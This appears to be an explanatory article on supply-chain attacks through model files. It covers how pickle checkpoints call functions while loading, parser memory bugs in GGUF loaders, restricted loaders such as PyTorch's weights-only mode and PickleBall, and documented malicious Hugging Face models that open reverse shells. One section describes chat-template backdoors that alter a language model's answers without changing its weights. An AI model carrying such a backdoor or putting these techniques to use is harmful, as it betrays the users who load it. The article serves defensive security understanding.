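# How GGUF, safetensors and pickle model files can carry hidden behaviour through their loaders

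## What a model file contains and what a loader does with it

A model file holds the numbers of a trained machine-learning model, often with settings and text that software needs to run it. A loader is the code that reads the file and rebuilds the model in memory. Most people who use an openly published model download its file from a hub, a site where developers share models, and pass it to a loader. The best-known hub, Hugging Face, hosts more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026).

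Pickle, GGUF and safetensors are three common formats for these files. Pickle is Python's general method of saving objects to disk, and the machine-learning library PyTorch based its own file format on it. GGUF packs a language model into a single file for llama.cpp, an inference engine (software that loads a model and runs it) that many desktop programs use internally. Safetensors stores weights and little else. Its makers wanted a way to share weights that could not execute code, as Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) recounts, and it is now the default format on the hub. Files in all three formats usually consist mostly of numbers, but how far they can be treated as inert data, like a photograph, depends on the format and the loader.

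### What is in the file

The weights are the numbers that training adjusted, and they encode what the model has learned. Files store them as tensors, or arrays of numbers. The Safetensors project documents a simple layout, in which eight bytes give the length of a header, followed by the header in JSON (a plain text notation for names and values) and then the raw numbers. The header entry for one tensor might give the type F16 (16-bit numbers), the shape 1 × 16 × 256, and two offsets marking where the tensor's bytes begin and end. That makes 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, so the offsets should be 8,192 bytes apart.

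To run a model, software needs a configuration as well as the weights. The configuration is the set of values that fix the model's structure, such as the number of layers. A language model also needs a tokenizer, the table and rules that convert text into numbered pieces called tokens and back. GGUF stores both as metadata, the named values in a model file other than the weights. The specification from ggml, the project behind the format, requires a key called `general.architecture`, with a value such as `llama`. Other keys hold the layer count, the full list of tokens and the chat template, a small program that formats conversations. Anyone may add further keys. A safetensors file can also hold a little metadata, but the configuration is usually in a separate file beside it, `config.json`.

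Neither GGUF nor safetensors files contain the code for the model's architecture, the sequence of operations that turns input into output. The GGUF specification mentions storing this computation graph only as a future extension. For now, the engine must include its own implementation of the architecture named in the file, such as `llama`.

### From download to reply

Suppose a developer downloads a quantized chat model, whose weights have been rounded to fewer bits so that it fits on an ordinary computer. The model is a GGUF file, and the developer opens it in LM Studio, a desktop program that uses llama.cpp to run it.

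The loader first parses the file. It checks that the first four bytes spell GGUF, then reads a version number and the numbers of tensors and metadata entries. It then reads that many entries of each kind. Each string has its length in front of it, and each tensor entry gives the tensor's dimensions, type and offset. The loader has no other information about the file at this point, so it uses these numbers to decide how much memory to reserve and how far to read.

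The loader then builds the model. It uses the architecture name to select code already in llama.cpp, and the configuration values to set the number and size of the layers that code creates. It attaches each tensor to its place by name.

When the developer types a question, the engine uses the chat template to render the conversation as a single text, with markers for the system's instructions, the user's words and the assistant's replies. The markers are needed because a language model takes in one sequence of tokens and has no built-in way to tell who is speaking. The template is a program, usually written in Jinja2, a language that web developers also use to fill in pages. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, stress that it runs on every call, before the model has processed anything the user wrote. The tokenizer then converts the rendered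 text into numbers.

In the last step, the engine runs the model by putting the tokens through a series of mathematical operations, layer by layer. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) describes this as the forward pass. It produces a probability for each possible next token. The engine picks one, appends it to the existing tokens and repeats the process.

These stages are less distinct in some formats. With an unrestricted pickle file, parsing and building happen together, because reading the bytes creates the objects. With safetensors, parsing is brief, and a library then builds the model by reading `config.json` and supplying the architecture.

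In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) divide a model's life more coarsely, into loading, inference and training. Loading includes parsing and building, while inference includes rendering the prompt and running the model. They argue that model files "are not passive inputs" in any of these phases, since the framework keeps processing content that an attacker may have written. A tool that monitors only loading will therefore miss behaviour that starts when the model receives its first prompt.

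### What the attacker can do

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can create, alter and distribute model files, but who has no prior access to the victim's machine and cannot influence its software, its configuration or the options the victim passes to the loader. The victim's only mistake is to load the file, which may arrive through a public hub, disguised as a legitimate model, or privately by email or cloud storage.

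A flaw that can be exploited under the default settings is more serious than one that requires the victim to have switched off a protection, because the attacker only has to publish the file and doesn't need the victim to be careless.

Fogel and colleagues describe a role in the supply chain that suits such an attacker. Companies that develop open models typically release full-precision weights, and volunteers convert these into the quantized GGUF files that people run. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories. Someone who republishes a popular model with one altered component looks much like the other volunteers.

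Digregorio and colleagues are concerned with arbitrary code execution, in which an attacker can run code of their choice with the victim program's permissions. Fogel and colleagues describe a different harm, in which the attacker changes what the model answers or what an AI agent built on it does, possibly without ever running a command on the victim's computer. An attacker can use a loader to do either. Poisoned weights are a separate problem because the harm lies in the learned numbers themselves, and even a flawless loader would reproduce it.

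There are far fewer confirmed attacks than warnings. Digregorio and colleagues cite monitoring of Hugging Face that found 91 malicious models in three months. By April 2025, the security firm Protect AI, which scans the hub, had reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. A warning may mean only that a file uses a risky mechanism, so these larger figures measure exposure to attack more than actual attacks.

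Developers do write flagged models into their programs, though. Nguyen and colleagues took 16,977 models that Protect AI's database had flagged and searched GitHub for their names. They found 3,757 of them in at least one project, and more than 21,000 mentions across over 5,000 code repositories. One flagged text classifier had about 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories. These mentions do not prove that anybody was attacked, or even that the programs still run.

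Not all loader developers consider the risk from untrusted models their responsibility. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* advises users to run untrusted models in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the code inside it can access, and lists such models among the topics the project does not consider its own vulnerabilities.

### Four ways a file can cause behaviour

An extension point is a place where a file's contents can choose or supply behaviour that the loader or its caller carries out. Some are deliberate features and others are mistakes. A file can use them in four ways.

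**Pickle calls functions by design.** A pickle file can name a function in any Python module that the victim's machine can import, and the standard loader will import the module and call the function. The official documentation for Python's *pickle* module warns near the top that malicious data can "execute arbitrary code during unpickling", and notes that reading untrusted JSON does not in itself create the same danger. Because this behaviour is intended, there is no bug to patch, and any restriction on which functions a file may call also removes some of what pickle can do.

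**The file holds a program in a limited language.** The main example is the chat template in a GGUF file, which is written in Jinja2, a language with conditions, loops and text handling. If the engine sandboxes it properly, the template can only produce text. But the model reads that text, and Fogel and colleagues changed models' answers this way without altering any weights.

**A false value triggers a memory error in the parser.** This gives the file an influence over the loader that nobody intended. llama.cpp is written in C and C++, which leave memory management to the programmer. Tokarev and Itach point out that code may read or write outside the memory it reserved if it relies on the shapes, counts and types in the GGUF header without checking them against the actual length of the data. Multiplying false dimensions can also cause an error, because an unsigned 64-bit integer can't exceed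 2⁶⁴ − 1 and a larger product wraps round to a smaller value. The loader may then reserve a small block of memory and use it as if it were huge. The CVE Program, which publishes identifiers for known software vulnerabilities, describes one such integer overflow in llama.cpp's GGUF parser in *CVE-2025-53630* (2025). It could lead to out-of-bounds reads and writes, and the maintainers have fixed it. Memory errors like these may only crash the program, and using one to take control of the machine requires further work.

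**The file holds plain data that other code treats as an instruction.** In January 2026 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described flaws in three Python libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple. Each library took a name from a model's metadata and passed it to a helper function that was meant to create an object of the named class, but the helper accepted the name of any function. Two of the libraries worked only with safetensors files. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page, loading such a file "cannot run arbitrary code on your machine". That assurance covers the format's own loader, which was not at fault, but not every library that reads the result. All three developers have changed their code, and Unit 42 had found no attacks using these flaws as of December 2025.

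### Code or data, whole model or weights only

Digregorio and colleagues classify formats by two properties that are independent of these four ways. A *code-based* format, such as pickle, serializes a model's code objects directly, while a *data-based* format describes the model declaratively, often in JSON. A *self-contained* format includes everything needed to restore the model with a single loading call. A file that is not self-contained is usually *weights-only*, and the user cannot use it without getting the model's definition from somewhere else.

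The properties vary independently. Keras, another machine-learning library, has a data-based, self-contained format called `.keras`, which packs a JSON description of the layers together with the weights. PyTorch's restricted loading mode is weights-only but still reads pickle, so it counts as code-based. XGBoost, a library for a much simpler type of model, saves JSON files that hold no code but still count as self-contained, because the model's structure is fixed and already built into the library.

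Data-based model files can still be unsafe to load, as Digregorio and colleagues argue in much of their 2025 paper. They examined Keras and Skops, a library for saving models from the scikit-learn toolkit. Both base their security on using JSON instead of pickle. The researchers found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which allowed arbitrary code execution. In one, the JSON named a Python function where it should have named a layer of the model, and the loader looked up the function and called it.

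Weights-only files reduce what can go wrong during loading, but the user must still separately obtain the architecture, any custom layers and the code that prepares the input. If these come from an unknown source, the user again risks running malicious code. Digregorio and colleagues call this shifting the trust problem. Weights-only files are still an improvement, because a person can read source code before running it.

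Their classification covers the formats documented by five large frameworks, which leaves out GGUF and safetensors. By their definitions, safetensors is clearly data-based and weights-only. GGUF is harder to classify. According to its specification, a GGUF file is meant to contain all the information needed for loading, but the engine supplies the architecture, so GGUF is self-contained in roughly the way XGBoost's files are. It is also data-based except for the chat template, which is code.

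Of the three formats, only pickle has function calls built in, so a loader that follows its rules correctly will call functions that the file names. Hidden behaviour in a GGUF or safetensors file has to come through a template engine, the program that uses the file's contents, or a bug in the parser.

| Way of causing behaviour | Pickle | GGUF | Safetensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format calls functions by design | Yes, unless the loader restricts it | No | No |
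| Program in a limited language | Not needed: the file can call any importable function | Yes, the chat template | Not in the format; a template usually comes in a separate file |
| False value triggers a memory error | Possible, but an attacker has easier means | Yes, in past versions of llama.cpp's parser | Less exposed: simple header, parser in the memory-safe language Rust |
| Plain data that other code treats as an instruction | Possible in accompanying configuration | Possible wherever a program acts on a metadata value | Yes, in libraries that act on the metadata or on `config.json` |

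## How a pickle file calls functions while it loads

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object, and the loader carries them out in order. In the source code of pickletools, a Python module for inspecting pickles, Python's developers describe the part of the loader that does this as a small virtual machine. Each instruction, or opcode, is one byte, and an argument such as a number or text may follow it.

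The machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. It runs each instruction once, in order, until it reaches one named STOP. One instruction can call functions that already exist on the computer loading the file, although the developers list "no function calls" among the machine's limits. Presumably they mean that a pickle can't define functions of its own. Python comes with some functions that start other programs and some that run text as Python code.

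### The stack, the memo and the main instructions

The machine keeps its working data in two places, the stack and the memo. The stack is a pile of objects, and most instructions either put an object on top of it or take objects off. The memo is a numbered store of objects for reuse. If a list contains the same object twice, the machine builds that object only once. An instruction such as MEMOIZE records it in the memo, and a later GET puts it back on the stack. The rebuilt list therefore refers to the same object twice, as the original did, instead of containing two copies. At STOP, the machine takes the top object off the stack and returns it to the program as the result.

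Numbers, text, lists and dictionaries have instructions of their own. For most other things the file has to name a class or a function, and four instructions do much of that work:

- GLOBAL puts a class or function on the stack. Two pieces of text follow it in the file, the name of a module and the name of something inside that module. The loader passes both to a method named `find_class`, which imports the module if necessary and returns the object. Importing a module also runs the code at its top level.
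- STACK_GLOBAL does the same, but takes the two names from the stack. It belongs to protocol 4, a version of the pickle format that arrived with Python 3.4.
- REDUCE takes two things off the stack: a callable, meaning a function, class or anything else that Python can call, and a tuple (a fixed sequence) of arguments. It calls the one with the other and puts the result on the stack.
- BUILD restores an object's saved state. If the object has a `__setstate__` method, BUILD calls it with that state. Otherwise it copies the saved values into the object's attributes.

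REDUCE is the most direct way to call a function, but INST, OBJ and NEWOBJ also create objects from classes named in the file, and BUILD may run a method. A list of a file's REDUCE instructions is therefore not a complete list of what it calls.

In early versions of Python, REDUCE refused to call a function unless a developer had registered it as safe or it carried a special mark. Python's developers removed these checks in version 2.3, released in 2003, and described the change as the "abandonment of any pretense" that loading untrusted pickles might be safe. Nobody had done the security analysis needed to show that it was, and the developers saw no use for pickle that would justify the work.

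### An example: complex(3, 4)

In Python, `complex(3, 4)` creates the complex number 3 + 4i. Pickle has no special instruction for complex numbers, so the saved file has to name the class `complex` and include an instruction to call it. The table lists the instructions under protocol 4, the default in Python 3.8 to 3.13. It leaves out the MEMOIZE instructions and a marker that helps the loader read ahead, since neither changes the stack.

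| Instruction | What the loader does | Stack afterwards, top on the right |
|---|---|---|
| PROTO 4 | Notes the protocol version | empty |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE `'builtins'` | Adds a piece of text | `'builtins'` |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE `'complex'` | Adds a piece of text | `'builtins'`, `'complex'` |
| STACK_GLOBAL | Takes both names, finds the class and adds it | the class `complex` |
| BINFLOAT 3.0 | Adds a number | the class `complex`, 3.0 |
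| BINFLOAT 4.0 | Adds a number | the class `complex`, 3.0, 4.0 |
| TUPLE2 | Joins the top two objects into a tuple | the class `complex`, (3.0, 4.0) |
| REDUCE | Calls `complex(3.0, 4.0)` | the number 3 + 4i |
| STOP | Takes the number off and returns it | empty |

The standard loader never checks whether `complex` is a reasonable thing to call. STACK_GLOBAL looks up whatever names are on the stack, and REDUCE calls whatever STACK_GLOBAL found. If the file contained two other names, the same steps would import a different module and call a different function. Python's documentation demonstrates this with a one-line pickle that passes a command to the operating system. The command only prints "hello world", but it could be any other command.

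The pickletools module lists a file's instructions without running them. The similar-looking command `python -m pickle` loads the file to display its contents, which runs the instructions.

### What `__reduce__` puts in the file

Pickle writes the callable and its arguments into the file when a program saves the object. If pickle has no dedicated instruction for that type of object, it normally calls the object's `__reduce__` or `__reduce_ex__` method to find out how to rebuild it. For complex numbers, it instead calls a function that Python keeps in a registry, and that function returns the same kind of information.

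`__reduce__` usually returns a tuple of two to six items. The first is a callable and the second is a tuple of arguments for it. The optional items are the object's state, the contents of a list, the contents of a dictionary and a custom function for restoring the state. Pickle writes the name of the callable, the arguments and a REDUCE instruction, and if there is a state, it usually adds that with a BUILD instruction. `__reduce__` runs only during saving, and the loader later calls the callable it returned.

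Classes can have good reasons to run code when their objects are loaded. Python's documentation gives the example of an object that reads a text file line by line. A pickle can't store an open file, so the class saves the file's name and the current line number instead. On loading, its `__setstate__` method reopens the file and skips to that line. Loading even a harmless pickle can therefore open other files on the computer.

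But the callable does not have to be related to the object being saved. Suppose a class named `Point` has a `__reduce__` method that returns `complex` and the arguments (3.0, 4.0). Saving a `Point` then produces the same instructions as in the table. The name `Point` does not appear in the file, and loading the file produces a complex number, even on a computer without a `Point` class.

Pickle stores functions and classes by name only, without their code, so a file that refers to a class the victim doesn't have will fail to load. An attacker avoids this by having `__reduce__` return a function from Python's standard library, which practically every victim has, so the victim doesn't need the attacker's class. The file does contain the function's arguments in full, and these can include a program's entire source code as text for one of Python's built-in functions to run.

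The function has the same permissions as the process that loads the file. On a developer's laptop, it can typically read and change personal files, copy passwords and access keys, connect to other computers, and start programs that keep running after the model has loaded. If an administrator loads the file, the attacker's code runs with the administrator's permissions. The code can't access the network if the loading process can't, unless it breaks out of that restriction.

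The victim may not notice anything, because the result of the call doesn't have to be part of the model. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, tested how easily an attacker could add a call to an existing model. They downloaded the 4,023 most popular model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2024, inserted a harmless call that writes a text file, and loaded the altered models. In the pickle-based formats, they placed the call ahead of the model's own instructions, which the loader could still carry out afterwards. The call ran in 8,190 of these 8,604 files, and most of the failures happened because the test computer lacked a library that the original model needed.

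### What is inside a PyTorch checkpoint

Most of the pickles that people download as models are PyTorch checkpoints, files that PyTorch's `torch.save` function writes and that usually end in `.pt` or `.pth`. Since PyTorch 1.6 such a file has been an uncompressed ZIP archive, and PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) lists its contents:

- `data.pkl`, a pickle of the saved object without the bulk of its numbers
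- `byteorder`, which records the order in which the saving computer stored the bytes of a number
- `data/`, a folder with the numbers themselves, one file for each block
- `version`, a version number for the loader

PyTorch calls a block of numbers a storage. A storage has no shape, and a tensor describes how to read one. The tensor's offset is the position where reading starts, its size is how many numbers to take along each dimension, and its stride is how far to move between them. In PyTorch's example, one tensor has the numbers 1 to 9 and a second has only the even ones, and both use the same storage. The second has an offset of 1 (counting from 0), a size of 4 and a stride of 2, which picks out 2, 4, 6 and 8. PyTorch saves the nine numbers once and the two descriptions separately, so after loading, a change to one tensor still shows up in the other.

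The descriptions are in `data.pkl`. In place of each storage, the pickle has a persistent ID, a label that the pickle format leaves the program to interpret. PyTorch's loader uses it to find the right file in `data/`. Almost all the bytes in a large model are therefore plain numbers that the pickle machine never treats as instructions. `data.pkl` is usually a tiny part of the archive, but it determines which functions the loader calls.

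Ordinary checkpoints need such calls too. Pickle has no instruction for tensors, so PyTorch supplies its own version of `__reduce__`. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch._tensor*, this method returns a function for rebuilding the tensor, along with the function's arguments. For many ordinary tensors the function is `_rebuild_tensor_v2`, and the main arguments are the storage, offset, size, stride and a yes-or-no value for whether PyTorch should calculate gradients for the tensor in training. Another argument is a dictionary for hooks, which are functions that run during training. PyTorch used to save hooks there but now writes an empty dictionary.

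PyTorch's *Source code for torch._utils* contains the function the loader calls. This function creates an empty tensor, attaches the storage to it with the given offset, size and stride, and sets the remaining properties. Sparse tensors, quantized tensors and some newer number types have their own similar functions.

A checkpoint with 300 ordinary tensors contains roughly 600 harmless REDUCE instructions. Each tensor needs one call to rebuild it and another to create its empty dictionary of hooks, because that dictionary is an `OrderedDict`, which has no pickle instruction of its own. A loader that rejected every REDUCE would reject practically every PyTorch checkpoint, so a defence has to check which functions the file refers to. `torch.load` has done this by default since version 2.6, using an allowlist.

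### Why a broken file can still act

The standard loader carries out each instruction as soon as it reads it, without first checking that the rest of the file is valid or even that it ends with a STOP instruction. If the loader finds an error, it stops and reports it, but every earlier call has already run.

In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face whose pickles were broken in this way. Each pickle had code near its start for a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's through which the attacker can type commands. The code chose a version to suit the victim's operating system and connected to a fixed address. The pickle became invalid shortly after this code, so loading it would have produced an error instead of a model.

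The researchers tested this with a harmless pickle that writes a short text file. They damaged a copy of the pickle at a point just before its final instruction. When they loaded the damaged copy, Python reported an error, but the text file was already on the disk. Hugging Face's scanner, which relied on a denylist of dangerous functions, missed the function in the damaged copy because the scanner was designed for valid files.

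ReversingLabs told Hugging Face about the models on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed the scanner. The models were probably never part of a serious attack. Their creator had packed them in a type of archive that `torch.load` does not open by default, so a victim would have had to unpack them some other way first. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* quotes the ReversingLabs engineer Karlo Zanki as saying that they looked more like a test of a new method. The method does work, though, so a failed load does not show that no code ran. Someone who gets an error from an untrusted pickle has as much reason to worry about the computer as if the model had loaded normally.

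### Malicious pickles on Hugging Face

A year earlier, another security company, JFrog, had found many more models that run code. It reported around 100 in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, most of them in PyTorch's format and most of the others in a Keras format. The finding was public by 28 February 2024, when Vumetric published *Malicious AI models on Hugging Face backdoor users’ machines*.

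JFrog excluded false positives from the figure of 100 and described the payloads as harmful, but noted in the same post that most were attempts by researchers and bug hunters to show that they could run code. One only opened the calculator on a Mac. According to TNN Support's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, JFrog counted ten of the models as "truly malicious", meaning that they compromised the user's security when loaded.

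JFrog looked most closely at a model named goober2, from a new user named baller423. Loading it opened a reverse shell to an address on a South Korean research network, which may mean that researchers were behind it. JFrog then found the same code, with different addresses, in other models. One of these had a description with a warning not to download it. Users had complained about another model from the same account, and JFrog took the complaints as a sign that the model had victims.

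To learn what the attacker wanted, JFrog set up a decoy computer with fake secrets and connected it to the attacker's server. The connection ended after a day, and the server had sent no commands. The attacker's intention is still unclear, but even a researcher's experiment of this kind gives a stranger control of any computer that loads the model.

Casey and colleagues also searched for malicious models by loading 12,973 models in a container and recording their function calls and system calls. Their tool flagged 86, and a manual check ruled out 72 that had briefly opened a network connection from the computer to itself. Of the remaining 14, nine opened a backdoor connection, three opened a web browser, and two ran trivial commands, such as one that lists the files in a folder.

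All nine backdoors used the same code with different addresses, and that code closely resembles what JFrog had published. The two counts probably overlap, so adding them would exaggerate the number of attacks. Fourteen in 12,973 is about one model in 930, and only the nine backdoors posed an obvious danger to whoever loaded them.

*From .pth to p0wned*, a post last updated in July 2026 by Rapid7, also a security company, describes files that look much less like an experiment. Rapid7 found four `.pth` files from one Hugging Face account and described three of them in detail. When a victim loaded one with `torch.load`, it ran a system command that downloaded and started a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control the computer. Two of the files fetched a script from the attacker's own server. The third fetched the trojan from the same Hugging Face account, so the trojan came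 from a site that many companies trust.

The attacker had built the trojan with VShell, a remote-control toolkit originally meant for security testers. Groups with suspected links to the Chinese state have used VShell in other attacks, but Rapid7 does not say who was behind this one. The trojan contacted its operator through Cloudflare Tunnel, which hides a server's real address. Hugging Face was already showing a warning about the files when Rapid7 examined them, and Rapid7 reports no victims.

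The three files were between 495 and 1,583 bytes long, far too small to contain a useful language model. The trojan was 2.8 megabytes, but the pickle did not have to contain any of it. The pickle only had to call one function with a short command.

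## What restricted pickle loaders stop and what they break

A pickle file can call a function only by naming it, and Python's standard loader looks up names through the method `find_class`. A developer can write a restricted loader whose `find_class` checks each name against an allowlist of permitted functions and types. If the name is listed, the method returns the object. Otherwise it raises an error, and loading stops before anything calls the function. The REDUCE opcode still calls whatever function is on the stack, but an unlisted function can't get there.

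Replacing `find_class` does not by itself make a loader safe. PyTorch's code for very old checkpoints replaces it only to substitute PyTorch's own storage objects, and passes every other name to the standard method. An allowlist can also be bypassed if the restricted loader checks only the first part of a name. In newer pickle protocols, a name may contain dots, which the standard loader follows from a module to an object inside it and then to that object's attributes. A file may therefore reach a dangerous function through a harmless module that has imported it.

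*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) cites work by Nan-Jung Huang and colleagues, who devised ways to bypass hand-written allowlists through chains of attributes. If a loader forbids these chains, an attacker using their method has to read the allowlist by hand to look for a useful function.

### PyTorch's weights-only mode

PyTorch added a restricted mode to `torch.load` in version 1.13, released in 2022. The mode was off by default, and developers had to set `weights_only=True` to use it. According to *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, the message that accompanied the change, the first version allowed numbers, text, simple containers, and tensors with their storages.

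PyTorch's weights-only loader uses its own pickle interpreter instead of Python's. The version 2.6 code is in *_weights_only_unpickler.py*. When the interpreter reaches a GLOBAL instruction, it joins the module and object names into a string, such as `collections.OrderedDict`, and looks it up in a dictionary. The dictionary's entries point to objects that the program has already imported, so the file can't make the loader import anything.

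The default dictionary covers tensors, storages and number types, about a dozen functions for rebuilding tensors, and a few general Python types such as `set` and `complex`. The machine checks again whenever it uses an object. REDUCE calls only functions and types in the dictionary, NEWOBJ creates objects only from classes in it, and BUILD restores state only for permitted types. The machine has no INST, OBJ or STACK_GLOBAL instruction. It would therefore reject the protocol 4 pickle of `complex(3, 4)` in the earlier table, even though `complex` is in the dictionary. It would accept the same number saved under protocol 2, the `torch.save` default.

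Users can extend the list. The function `add_safe_globals` adds entries until the program removes them, and `safe_globals` adds them for one block of code. Another function lists the names in a checkpoint that the mode would reject. PyTorch warns that this function misses types that the pickle builds during loading, such as some of NumPy's number types. The loader rejects names from the modules `sys`, `os`, `posix` and `nt` even if the user has added them to the list. These modules give access to the Python interpreter and the operating system.

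PyTorch made the mode the default in version 2.6, after warning of the change since version 2.4. In the announcement, *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki cited a ByteDance intern who had attacked training on a large cluster, partly by planting code in model checkpoints. The victims were loading their own company's files.

A program can override the new default and get an unrestricted loader by passing `weights_only=False` or supplying its own pickle module. An administrator who can't edit the program can set an environment variable that forces restricted loading for every call to `torch.load`. A second variable turns restricted loading off, but only for calls that leave `weights_only` unset.

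Most well-made checkpoints still load, because PyTorch has long advised developers to save only a state dict, a dictionary that maps the names of a model's parameters to their tensors. A checkpoint that contains a whole model object now fails to load. Files with NumPy arrays or custom tensor types also fail until the user allows the functions and classes those files need. The error message lists two fixes, turning off restricted mode or allowing the rejected name, and warns users to apply either only if they trust the file's source. Turning off restricted mode is easier but removes all the protection.

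### Flaws in the restricted mode

A flaw made public in April 2025 let a malicious file run code even with `weights_only=True`. *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier as affected. PyTorch fixed it in 2.6.0.

Accounts of the flaw's cause differ. *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (Zhou and Song, 2025), a talk by the two Alibaba Cloud engineers who found the flaw, traces it to TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model as a program. The engineers noticed that `torch.load` accepted TorchScript files in restricted mode, and they got the engine that runs those files to execute their code. A comment in Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (2025) instead attributes the flaw to an old tar-based format that PyTorch could only load unsafely. PyTorch 2.6 refuses both kinds of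 file in restricted mode.

Whichever account is right, the attacker did not have to find a dangerous function on the allowlist, because `torch.load` accepted a type of file that the allowlist did not adequately control. The flaw mattered most to users who had turned on the restricted mode, which was still optional in the affected versions, because everyone else was already open to ordinary pickle attacks.

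The next flaw was in the restricted pickle machine itself. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (January 2026) credits Zhou with finding it and describes two missing checks. SETITEM and SETITEMS, the instructions that add entries to a dictionary, also worked on objects that weren't dictionaries, which could corrupt memory. The loader also didn't check that a storage's declared element count matched the data in the archive. An attacker might be able to use the resulting memory corruption to execute code. The entry gives a severity of 8.8.

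The first gap is visible in the 2.6 code, where PyTorch checks that the target of an APPEND instruction is a list but makes no similar check for SETITEM. PyTorch fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-24747, in version 2.10.0, but Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* page lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases, bookworm and trixie, as vulnerable.

According to PyTorch's documentation, the restricted loading mode does not protect against denial of service, such as a file that crashes the program, and memory corruption "might still be possible".

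### How many models the default rejects

Kellas and colleagues measured pickle use on the Hugging Face hub ten times over about two years, ending in March 2025. They counted only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In the last measurement, about 44.9% of 16,661 repositories still contained a pickle file, and users downloaded those repositories more than 2.1 billion times a month.

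That figure overstates how often anyone loads a pickle. About 1.7 billion of the downloads were from repositories that also had a safetensors version, and the hub's count does not show which version people used. Pickle-only repositories had over 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most popular. Developers of large language models now mostly release weights in safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned copies of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 with an extra pickle file of training settings.

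To find out what PyTorch's restricted mode would reject, one study traced the functions and classes in each model file from the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories, without running the files. Of the 1,426 repositories it could analyse, 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that needed a function or class outside the default allowlist. Users had downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in the final month. The rejected models used 36 unlisted functions and classes, most often from NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers library. The often-quoted 15% therefore applies only to popular pickle-only repositories, and the share among less popular ones could differ.

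Some libraries deal with the problem by turning restricted loading off. Flair, a text-analysis library, does this in its own loading function, so users who follow its instructions may never learn that PyTorch has a safer default. One Flair model with over a million downloads triggers a warning from Hugging Face's pickle scanner. Kellas and colleagues had to review the model's operations and then read Flair's source code to establish that it was harmless.

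### How PickleBall writes an allowlist for each library

PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, automates that kind of review. It produces a separate allowlist, which they call a policy, for each type of model. It uses the library's public source code because the program that trained a model is rarely available. The library's class definitions show most of what a genuine model should contain.

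The analysis starts from the class that the library's loading function is supposed to return, and builds two lists. One contains everything a file may import, and the other contains the smaller set of things it may call. For each class, PickleBall follows one of two rules:

- If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall adds the function that the method returns to both lists. It then examines the types of that function's arguments and of any saved state.
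- If the class has no such method, PickleBall adds the class itself to the import list. It then examines the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes.

It repeats this for every new class it finds until none are left. Suppose a library's `Model` class has one attribute, a `Tensor`, whose `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads weights from a file. The policy allows a pickle to import `Model` and the reading function, but to call only the reading function. Nothing in either class leads to a function that runs system commands, so the policy doesn't allow a pickle to import or call one.

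A modified version of Python's pickle module enforces the policy at load time. It has no INST or OBJ instructions, and it prevents BUILD from renaming a function or class, because an attacker could otherwise disguise a forbidden function as a permitted one.

Python programs can give an object new attributes at any time, so the analysis will miss some legitimate types. When PickleBall meets an unlisted name, it therefore keeps loading and substitutes a stub, an empty object that raises a security error if anything calls or accesses it. Twelve Flair models contained unlisted training records and still worked, because nothing accesses those records when the model analyses a sentence.

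### How well PickleBall worked

Kellas and colleagues tested the tool on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. They took 82 of the malicious files from earlier studies of Hugging Face and built the other two to evade scanners. A benign model passed only if it loaded, ran on a test input and gave the same result as it did with the ordinary loader.

The PickleBall paper compares the tool with PyTorch's restricted mode and two scanners, ModelScan and ModelTracer. ModelScan, from Protect AI, checks a file for forbidden functions without loading it. ModelTracer monitors a model as it loads, and Casey and colleagues used it in their search for malicious models.

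| Tool | Malicious models caught, of 84 | Benign models accepted, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 236 |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 252 |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | 84 | 157 (62.3%) |
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 (79.8%) |

Both scanners rely on denylists. ModelTracer missed 40 files, largely because it does not treat reading or writing files as suspicious. Two of ModelScan's nine misses were the files the researchers had built to evade it.

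PickleBall's advantage over PyTorch's mode comes from only four libraries: Flair, PyAnnote for audio, and two versions of YOLO for image recognition. PyTorch's mode rejected all 95 of their models, and PickleBall loaded 46 of them. In the other 12 libraries, PyTorch's mode accepted every model, while PickleBall failed on two speech models that load a second pickle when they run. The researchers also chose libraries that add their own classes to PyTorch's, which helps explain why PyTorch's default mode did worse here than the 15.4% figure suggests.

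Most of PickleBall's 51 failures were YOLO models that refer to the same class by inconsistent names. Other models used a training record that the analysis had missed, or a class that the library keeps only for old files. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand, including all four where PickleBall beat PyTorch's mode, before the tool could analyse them. Running it on a new library will probably take some manual work.

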